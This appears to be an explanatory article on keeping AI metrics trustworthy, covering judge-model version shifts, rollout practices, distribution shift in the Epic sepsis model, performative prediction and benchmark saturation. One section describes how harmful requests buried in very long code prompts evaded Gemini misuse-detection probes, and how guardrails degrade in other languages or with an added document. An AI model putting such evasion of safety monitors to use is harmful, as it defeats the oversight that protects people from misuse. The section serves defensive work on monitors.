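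| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn, instead of once, after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | The bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
| System prompt limited to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies | 16 to 20 April | Weeks of tests showed no loss |

The lower default was more an error of judgement than of measurement, since the tests had pointed in the right direction. Deleting the reasoning made Claude forgetful and repetitive, but code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the problem. Engineers investigated the length limit by removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and by running a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

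A drop of that size is hard to distinguish from chance. *LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) ran the same model and prompt ten times on the same 150 mathematics problems. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 22% of the pairs of runs differed by at least three points. A paired test, which compares two runs problem by problem, correctly found no difference in any pair. An operator needs enough test cases to detect a small loss, but they must also be the right kind of cases. A large set without resumed sessions would still have missed the deleted reasoning.

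Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each affected model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might reduce intelligence will also go through a waiting period and a gradual release. More Anthropic staff will use the exact version that customers have, because many had been using a different build.

After complaints about its coding agent Codex, OpenAI similarly moved all its employees to the same setup as outside users and removed more than 60 internal switches that could alter the product's behaviour. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics had shown a problem. The investigation found several smaller problems and no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and more sessions were running long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary, which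 lowered accuracy when it happened repeatedly. A bug that made replies switch language affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

In all three investigations, customers noticed problems before the metrics showed any. Complaints alone are weak evidence, because people also find more faults in a model the more they use it. Logs of an agent's actions can add detail. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. The symptoms it reports fit the causes Anthropic identified, though Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

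### When the judge changes

Replacing a judge can change a score even if every reply stays the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and strictness changed in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would have seen scores fall by 133 points even if both groups wrote equally well.

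*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter, using successive versions of three open models on a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma model looked stricter, but the evidence was weak. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals in the main test the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. Zhang and Yang cite studies from 2025 that had already found judges' scores unstable over time, including when rating research ideas.

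A newer judge isn't reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared consecutive releases of the MiniMax models on sets of answers that people had already judged. When the judge picked the better of two answers, accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between consecutive releases, and none of the nine differences was statistically significant. The newest release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

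Zhang and Yang divide the damage from a new judge into three kinds, each with its own remedy.

| What changes | What the operator sees on a fixed set of outputs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Scores rise or fall but the order stays the same | Convert the scores to a common scale |
| Order | Some outputs overtake others | Re-score everything to be compared, or keep the old judge |
| Resolution | Most outputs get the same score | Do not use the new judge |

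When an update changes how outputs are ranked, no formula can convert old scores to new ones, because two outputs with the same old score may have different new scores. For example, the newer Gemma model was stricter than the older one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so any single correction would have made some scores worse.

Zhang and Yang propose using about 200 trial gradings to identify the kind of damage a judge update causes before the new judge scores anything important. They set the thresholds partly after seeing their data, then tested the method on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On 48 proposals, it indicated a shift in the overall level of scores, with GPT-5.5 stricter by 0.45 standard deviations. A larger set confirmed the kind of change and its direction but put its size at 0.73 standard deviations.

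### Separating the assistant from the judge

Suppose the retailer updates its assistant and its judge in the same week, and the pass rate on its test conversations falls from 80% to 73%. A manager might well want to bring back the old assistant. To find out what caused the drop, the retailer can have both the old and new judges score replies from both the old and new assistants.

| | Old judge | New judge |
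|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 80% | 70% |
| New assistant | 83% | 73% |

Under either judge, the new assistant scores 3 points higher. For either assistant, the new judge gives a rate 10 points lower. The reported change is the sum of the two:

73 − 80 = (83 − 80) + (73 − 83) = 3 − 10 = −7.

The retailer should keep the new assistant but decide separately whether to keep the new judge, because a stricter judge is not necessarily better. The old judge passes 95% of solved tickets and 20% of unsolved ones. If those rates also hold for the new assistant, the rise in the old judge's pass rate from 80% to 83% means that the assistant solved 84% of tickets, up from 80%. In that case, the new judge must pass 85% of solved tickets and 10% of unsolved ones to produce its figures. It would catch more failures than the old judge but reject more good replies. If 800 of 1,000 tickets were solved, it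 would misjudge 140, compared with 80 for the old judge.

Three of the four cells are enough if the two effects simply add up, and the fourth shows whether they do. If the new assistant writes shorter replies and the new judge tends to mark these down, the last cell might be 69%. The new assistant would then score 3 points higher than the old one with the old judge, but 1 point lower with the new judge. More scoring by the same judges can't settle that disagreement, so staff would have to check a sample of the replies themselves.

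The 70% is usually the easiest missing figure to obtain. The retailer needs only the old assistant's stored replies and the new judge, so it can still calculate this figure after both old models are gone. Calculating the 83% requires access to the old judge. An operator that keeps only the scores and deletes the replies can calculate neither figure.

### Pinning versions

The simplest precaution is *version pinning*, requesting an exact version of a model instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer one. The retailer should pin both the assistant's model and the judge's, and store the prompts, settings and tool versions with each score. Yang and colleagues also recommend recording how often the software failed to read a judge's verdict and how it handled those cases. In one of their experiments, the program counted some unreadable verdicts as votes for the first answer,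 and they could not tell afterwards how much this had affected the results.

Pinning keeps unchanged only the parts that the operator controls. A retailer that called Claude through Anthropic's API and wrote its own system prompt would have avoided the three changes of spring 2026, which affected only Anthropic's own tools and applications. But the faults of August 2025 could still have affected that retailer, even with a pinned model, because they were in the servers. Pinning also delays improvements, so the operator still needs a safe way to update.

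### Re-scoring an anchor set

An *anchor set*, a set of stored outputs with trusted human labels, can reveal unannounced changes in the judge. Because the set is fixed, the judge must have changed if its scores move by more than chance would explain. The retailer could use the 200 tickets that its staff checked before launch. Suppose the old judge passed 160 of them and the new one passes 140, with 24 tickets moving from pass to fail and 4 from fail to pass. If the judges were equally strict, each changed verdict would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 5,500 trials.

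Two hundred test conversations are too few to confirm the assistant's 3-point gain. If 15 of them changed from fail to pass and 9 from pass to fail, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten.

Sunkavalli tested smaller sets and found that re-scoring 20 essays would have detected each of the four larger version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, a shift of 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays. The retailer should therefore make its anchor set large enough to detect the smallest shift that would alter a decision.

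Re-scoring on a schedule also increases the risk of a false alarm, because each check of the data is another chance for one. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated the common practice of repeating a standard significance test on recent scores each time a new score arrives. The test raised an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like betting that the judge has changed. Each bet starts with a stake of 1, which doesn't grow on average if the judge is unchanged. In that case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often someone checks it. Five scoring criteria and two directions of change make ten bets, so raising an alarm when any stake reaches 100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%.

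In Li's main experiment, the current judge re-scored one of 200 anchors for every five new items. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 items. On a second dataset, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. With only 50 anchors and one re-scoring per 20 new items, it detected the change in just 7% of runs on each dataset, so a small anchor set that is rarely re-scored gives little protection.

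A stricter judge can also make the assistant seem to fail before the anchors show that the judge has changed. Li therefore waits for another 300 items before attributing the failure to the assistant. When Li gave the judge a harsher prompt, this rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 120 on the second.

### Releasing an update in stages

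In a *staged rollout*, the operator gives the new version to a small share of users, compares its results with the old version's, and then gradually increases the share. The retailer should run both versions at the same time and use the same judge for both, so that a busy week or a new judge doesn't affect the comparison.

The operator also needs to know the state of the system before the update. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a firmware update to machines in AI data centres. After six days the rollout stopped automatically because too many machines in one zone had failed to restart cleanly. Those machines had been stuck for hours before the update reached them. The engineers excluded machines that were already unhealthy, resumed the rollout and finished it nine days later.

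The early stages of a rollout can stop an update with a large fault, but a small loss in quality will appear only after the update has reached many customers. If the retailer gives the new assistant to 5% of its customers, the assistant gets 50 of every 1,000 tickets, and the pass rate on 50 tickets can easily differ from the true rate by 11 points. The retailer would need about 2,900 tickets from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 77%.

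### When a provider retires a pinned version

Pinning a model version works only while the provider keeps that version available. In 2023, OpenAI maintained its fixed versions for only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Sunkavalli lost access to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, in the middle of the study, when the provider classed it as a legacy model and the service began to refuse requests. Sonnet 4 had finished scoring the Portuguese essays by then, but the study has no usable English scores from it.

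An operator that learns in advance that a judge will be retired should run the old and new judges side by side on the anchor set and on a sample of recent outputs. If the new judge scores higher or lower but ranks the outputs in the same order, the operator can convert the scores. In Sunkavalli's essay data, calibrating each version against 100 human-scored essays removed almost all of the false 133-point decline on average, and 95% of individual calibrations came within 13 points of removing it entirely. Scores for single essays remained unreliable. If the ranking has changed, the operator should re-score the stored outputs it wants to compare and start a new line on the chart, with the break marked.

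If the old judge is no longer available, the new one can still score stored replies, so that old and new replies are compared by the same standard. If the assistant's own model is also retired, the retailer should test its replacement with the judge unchanged, and change the judge at another time. If one provider withdraws both on the same day, the retailer should score replies from both the old and new models with both the old and new judges before that date.

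An operator can avoid the problem by using a judge model with downloadable weights, because it can keep an exact copy for as long as it likes. The operator must still keep the software and settings around that copy unchanged, and check on its own anchor set that the model judges well enough.

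## What happens to a metric when users or circumstances change?

A retailer's pass rate can become misleading even if its assistant, prompts and judge stay the same, because its customers may start asking for different things. The retailer measured the judge's error rates on earlier tickets, and those rates may not hold for new ones. Re-scoring the anchor set won't reveal the problem, because the stored tickets don't reflect the new requests.

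Researchers distinguish three kinds of distribution shift. Let *x* be what a system receives, such as a customer's message, and *y* what the operator wants to know about it, such as the right answer or whether the assistant solved the problem. The probability of seeing a particular *x* and *y* together has two equivalent forms:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* given *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* given *y*).

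| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(*x*) | P(*y* given *x*) | After Christmas, more customers write about unwanted gifts, but the right answer to each message is the same |
| Label shift | P(*y*) | P(*x* given *y*) | A larger share of refund claims is fraudulent, but fraudulent claims look the way they always did |
| Concept shift | P(*y* given *x*) | Often P(*x*) | The retailer cuts its returns window from 60 days to 30, so a customer who asks to return something after 45 days should now hear "no" |

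The third column matters as much as the second, because every correction for a shift relies on something having stayed the same.

### One judge under three kinds of shift

Suppose the 1,000 tickets behind the judge's pass rates (95% for solved tickets, 20% for unsolved ones) were of two types.

| | Parcel questions | Refund disputes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Solved | 660 | 140 | 800 |
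| Solved tickets that the judge passes | 627 | 133 | 760 |
| Unsolved tickets that the judge passes | 13 | 27 | 40 |
| Pass rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The judge passes 9% of unsolved parcel questions but 45% of unsolved disputes. In January, disputes rise to 600 of every 1,000 tickets. The assistant solves each type as often as before, so it now solves 330 parcel questions and 420 disputes, or 75% of all tickets. The judge still passes 80% of each type, so its overall pass rate is still 80%. Its overall false-pass rate has risen from 20% to 35%, although nobody has changed the judge. This covariate shift causes a silent failure because the retailer watches only the pass rate, which hasn't changed.

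Under label shift, the pass rate changes less than the share of tickets the assistant solves. Suppose a courier starts losing parcels and the share of unsolved tickets doubles to 40%, but solved and unsolved tickets each look the way they did before. The judge still passes 95% of solved tickets and 20% of unsolved ones, so its overall pass rate is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 65%. The pass rate has fallen from 80% to 65%, while the share of tickets solved has fallen from 80% to 60%. Unsolved tickets now make up 12% of those the judge passes, up from 5%.

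The shorter returns window is an example of concept shift. Suppose 50 of the 760 correctly passed tickets involve returns after 31 to 60 days, and neither the assistant nor the judge has the new policy. The assistant keeps approving those returns, which the new policy doesn't allow, and the judge keeps passing its replies. The pass rate stays at 80% while the true rate falls to 75%.

### The Epic sepsis model

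Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, offers a model that regularly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic developed and validated the first version on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

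In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model in JAMA Internal Medicine. They tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital system, which had not supplied any of Epic's development data. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

The standard measure for such a model is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the validation found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases (67%) but raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved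 sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model caught only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an early warning could have helped most.

Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis, not from a change of patients. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The validation used clinical criteria and left out scores from after that moment. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the validation, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. The model had learned to predict when clinicians recognise sepsis, which is a poor label for sepsis, just as medical costs are a poor measure of need.

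The AUC can depend even more on which scores are counted than on the hospital. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment.

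Comparisons that kept the model the same give clearer evidence of shift. One covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from 2020 to 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

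COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals within a few weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted a sepsis model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, 9% of patients set off an alert each day, and three weeks after it, 21% did. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher percentage. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The study didn't measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward, however, and the University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses reported getting too many.

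### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version in 2022. It used the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and hospitals could train it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version had a higher AUC than the old one at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

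All four health systems had tuned the new model to their own past patients, but a given score still meant something different at each.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
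| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The last column also depends on how common sepsis is. At MetroHealth, only about 4% of patients without sepsis set off an alert, but sepsis is so rare there that four out of five alerts are false. If sepsis occurred in 4.1% of MetroHealth's encounters, as it does at Michigan, and the error rates stayed the same, more than a third of its alerts would be correct. Such a difference in prevalence is called label shift, and it can make more of a hospital's alerts false without lowering the AUC.

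In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern US, without showing clinicians its scores. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 by the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, but 0.85 and 0.94 by two other common definitions. It also fell to 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Most of the sample were emergency patients who went home, few of whom had sepsis, and ranking a very ill patient above a mildly ill one is easier than ranking two very ill patients. A hospital that chose the model for its AUC of 0.89 but used it only on admitted patients would get less accurate rankings than it expected.

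### A misuse detector that missed long prompts

Although language models are trained on vast amounts of text, a severe shift, such as a move to another language or to specialised jargon, can abruptly reduce their performance, according to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025). The safeguards around a model can fail more easily than the model does.

Google DeepMind wanted to detect people who ask its Gemini model for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model read every request could double the cost, so its researchers turned to *probes*, small classifiers that read Gemini's internal activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compared several detectors on short attack prompts (under 10,000 tokens, or pieces of words) and on long ones, made by placing harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of code. Ordinary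 long prompts, built in a similar way, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that scores short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
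| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt can hide an attack. Suppose a probe gives each of 100 harmful tokens a score of +10 and every other token −0.5, and flags any prompt with an average above zero. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is +0.55 and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens with the same 100 harmful tokens, the average is about −0.5 and the probe does not flag it. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but it still averages over the whole prompt.

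An operator who tested the attention probe only on short prompts would have expected it to miss one attack in ten. The probe would have looked perfect on ordinary long prompts, where it raised no false alarms, but this was partly because it rarely flagged any long prompt.

Kramár and colleagues found two ways to repair the probe. Adding long prompts to the training data worked but made training 22 times as expensive. Averaging over windows of ten tokens and using the highest result was cheaper, and it worked even though the probe had trained only on short prompts. However, one probe that looked for a single suspicious token caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. The long prompts were synthetic, so the miss rates in live traffic could differ. The findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind later deployed in Gemini.

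Conditions other than length can also change. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested *guardrails*, models that check text against a safety policy, in English and several African languages. Every family of models did best in English, where one scored 98.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms, but such scores did not carry over to the other languages. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guardrails and found that adding one harmless, irrelevant document to the text they read noticeably worsened their verdicts. The retailer should therefore test its filters in its customers' languages and include the help articles that the assistant looks up in the test inputs.

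### When a prediction changes the outcome

So far, the changes have come from outside the system, but a deployed system can also cause them. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges high interest to borrowers its model predicts are likely to default, which makes them more likely to default.

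The theory of performative prediction describes this with a *distribution map*, D(*m*), which gives the population and outcomes that result from deploying model *m*. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(*m*) is the same for every model. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) drops that assumption, so the operator has to judge each model on the data that its own deployment produces.

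Suppose a lender predicts a default rate of *p* for a group of borrowers and sets interest rates to match, which makes the true default rate 6% + 0.4*p*. If the lender first predicts 6%, then 8.4% default. It retrains on the new data and predicts 8.4%, and 9.4% default. With more retraining, the prediction settles at 10%, where it matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues look for this kind of equilibrium, in which a model is optimal for the distribution it produces. Until the lender reaches it, every retrained model is out of date as soon as it goes live, a problem that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes. If each extra point of predicted risk caused more than one extra point of defaults, retraining would keep pushing the prediction higher. Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether the policy is good, because fewer borrowers defaulted under the inaccurate first prediction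 (8.4%) than under the accurate final one (10%).

None of these borrowers is gaming the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives an example of gaming, in which a family buys books because a model of school success uses the number of books in a home. The theory covers both cases because D(*m*) describes how the population changes, not why. But the two cases call for different responses. A school could discourage gaming by keeping the model's inputs secret, whereas the interest rate harms borrowers whether or not they know how the lender set it.

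Sepsis alerts could make their own accuracy look worse or better than it is. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before any organ fails, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, and a useful alert counts as a false one. But the definition in the four-system study also requires a laboratory culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help the patient meet it. Wong and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their accuracy figures. They consider the risk limited because sepsis rates did not change after the launch and all four systems had already used alerts from the old version. The silent test at Mass General Brigham avoided the problem, and its AUC of 0.89 lies within the range they found.

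The retailer could have the same problem if it sends vouchers to customers who seem likely to complain. If the vouchers work, those customers stop complaining, and a model retrained on the new data rates them as low risk. The retailer could keep track of the real risk by withholding vouchers from a small random group. A hospital could not ethically withhold an effective sepsis alert in the same way.

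### Reweighting old results

If only the mix of inputs has changed, an operator can correct old results without collecting new labels. It gives each old case the weight

*w*(*x*) = P_new(*x*) / P_old(*x*),

and then averages the weighted results. In the January example, parcel questions have fallen from 80% to 40% of tickets, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Disputes have risen from 20% to 60% and get a weight of 3. The estimated number of solved tickets is 0.5 × 660 + 3 × 140 = 750 per 1,000, which is the true figure.

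The correction assumes covariate shift, which means that the assistant still solves each type of ticket as often as it did before. It also requires old data on everything customers now ask about. If the retailer starts selling phone contracts, P_old is zero for questions about them, and the formula divides by zero. Suppose such questions make up 100 of every 1,000 tickets and the assistant solves 75% of the other 900. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 67.5% to 77.5%, and the old data cannot narrow that range.

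Rare types cause a milder form of the same problem, because a few old cases have to represent many new ones. A common approximation for how many equally weighted cases would be as informative as the weighted sample is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each case. If staff had checked 200 tickets in the old proportions, 160 parcel questions and 40 disputes, the January weights would make them about as informative as 100 equally weighted tickets. If a type made up 2 of the 200 and then grew to 20% of traffic, the 200 would be only about as informative as 43.

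Label shift needs a different correction. If the judge's error rates on solved and unsolved tickets still hold, the retailer can work backwards from the pass rate to the true rate:

θ = (pass rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

After the courier's failures, this formula gives (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 60%, which is correct. In January, the judge's overall false-pass rate has changed, so the formula gives (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 80% when the true rate is 75%. The retailer therefore needs to know which kind of shift has occurred before it corrects anything. Neither formula helps with the new returns policy, because the old labels are now wrong.

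### New data, local checks and limits on use

Reporting results separately for each group makes many shifts harmless or at least visible. If the retailer had reported results for parcel questions and disputes separately, it would have known before January that its judge was unreliable on disputes. This works only for groups that someone has defined and that contain enough labelled cases. A ticket type that makes up 2% of traffic contributes only about four tickets to a sample of 200.

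Retraining goes further by changing the system to fit its new users. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) estimated the possible gain using a public collection of a million user requests to OpenAI's models. They built 192 pairs of training and deployment data that differed in time, user group or region, and trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of a similar model trained on data from the deployment setting. The models with mismatched training data lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the user groups differed.

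A loss rate measures how often an answer was worse, but not by how much. The results may not apply to the much larger models that most companies rent, and some of the advantage may have come from users who repeated similar prompts. The sepsis studies can't show how much local training helps, because the new version also changed the algorithm and the definition of sepsis. All four health systems in the 2026 study had trained it locally, so there was no health system without local training to compare them with.

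Retraining also assumes that the new labels are right and the old ones still apply. After changing its returns policy, the retailer would have to remove or relabel the old examples, or the assistant would learn both rules. If the system influences its own outcomes, new data will also reflect the previous model's effects.

An operator can validate a model or judge in a new setting before relying on it there. Dutta and colleagues did so without exposing any patient to an untested alert, and found no decline in accuracy during their study, which lasted less than six months. For judges, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a test in which the operator uses past human labels to convert the judge's scores into predicted quality, has people label some new outputs, and checks whether the average difference between label and prediction is zero. If it isn't, the operator should recalibrate the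 judge or stop reporting absolute levels of quality. The test also catches cases where the prompts stay the same but a new assistant writes in a style that the judge overrates.

The retailer would need about 800 newly labelled tickets to reliably distinguish a true rate of 75% from the judge's 80%. That sample would give a margin of error of three points. Comparing old and new inputs statistically costs much less and can show when a check is due, but it can't show whether the answers are still right.

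An operator can restrict a system's use where there is no evidence that the system works. On Epic's advice, the new sepsis model gives no score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, because early scores had proved too variable. This avoids unreliable alerts, but it left between 9.8% and 30.1% of the encounters with sepsis at the four health systems uncovered. The retailer can limit its assistant with less of a downside by sending every question about phone contracts to staff for the first few weeks. Their answers will then provide the labelled examples that the old data lacked.

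## Why does a metric lose value with age?

A metric can become less informative even if nobody games it and its operator never changes it. Suppose the retailer expands its set of test conversations to 500 and leaves them alone for two years. By then, every assistant it considers may pass nearly all of them. Developers may have copied some of the conversations into the assistant's prompt, and some stored answers may describe rules that the retailer has dropped. The score is then a poorer guide to which assistant is best and whether any of them is good enough.

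### When every system scores near the top

A test is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. One reason is sampling noise. For a test of *n* independent pass-or-fail items on which a system scores *p*, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error of a 95% score on 500 items is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) = 0.0097, or about one point. At 80%, the standard error rises to 1.8 points, but an assistant has more room to improve. It can still gain 20 points, or about 11 standard errors, compared with about five standard errors at 95%.

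Suppose a second assistant scores 97%, failing 15 conversations instead of 25. Customers might well notice the improvement. But the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is 1.2 points here, so the two-point gap could easily be chance. The retailer would need about 1,500 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. Miller recommends comparing two systems item by item, which reduces the error if both tend to fail the same items. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, and the gap is just large enough to be statistically significant.

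Faulty items also limit what a high score can show. If 25 of the 500 stored answers are wrong, an assistant that handles every conversation correctly scores 95%, and one that scores higher must be matching some of the wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) searched for such faults in fifteen older benchmarks widely considered solved. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every one that at least one model got wrong. For most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or answers accounted for more than half of the apparent failures.

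The other failures were real, and some were on very easy questions. Given a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", most models wrongly answered that "it" was the pen. Anyone who attributed the last 5% of errors to bad questions would have overlooked such mistakes. The search also missed any faulty question on which every model gave the benchmark's wrong answer.

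Estimates of how many items are faulty differ widely. Vendrow and colleagues removed or relabelled 27 of 300 questions (9%) from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that classed 42% of GSM8K as invalid, presumably by a much stricter standard.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. Its index is e^(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap disappears. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

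That count depends heavily on the researchers' choice to treat a test of *n* items as if it had only √*n*, which stops very large tests from dominating the results. A test of 500 items, for example, counts as having about 22. If the top five models score between 94% and 96% on that test, the index is 0.91 ("very high"), but it would be 0.12 ("low") if all 500 items counted. Counting every item moved more than 80% of the benchmarks into a different category but barely changed their order.

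In a joint analysis of all the factors, older and smaller benchmarks were more saturated. When age was considered alone, the trend was weak and not statistically significant, with 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

### The history of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that METR compared with maintainers' judgements, lost its value within 18 months. The original SWE-bench, published in 2023, took its tasks from resolved bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. Many tasks were unfair, so OpenAI and the benchmark's creators produced Verified, a cleaner version, in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks. Three of them checked each task, and a serious objection from any one was enough to remove it. The review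 removed 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because their descriptions were vague or their tests might reject valid solutions.

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500 tasks in the final version, compared with 16% of those in the original benchmark. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably already seen the tasks, because the projects were public.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out whether the models or the tasks had caused the slowdown, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examined the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

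| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions |
| The tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original change fixed three bugs, but the description covers only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. It can't be applied to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these 82 would score 83.6%, so the best models had little room left for legitimate improvement.

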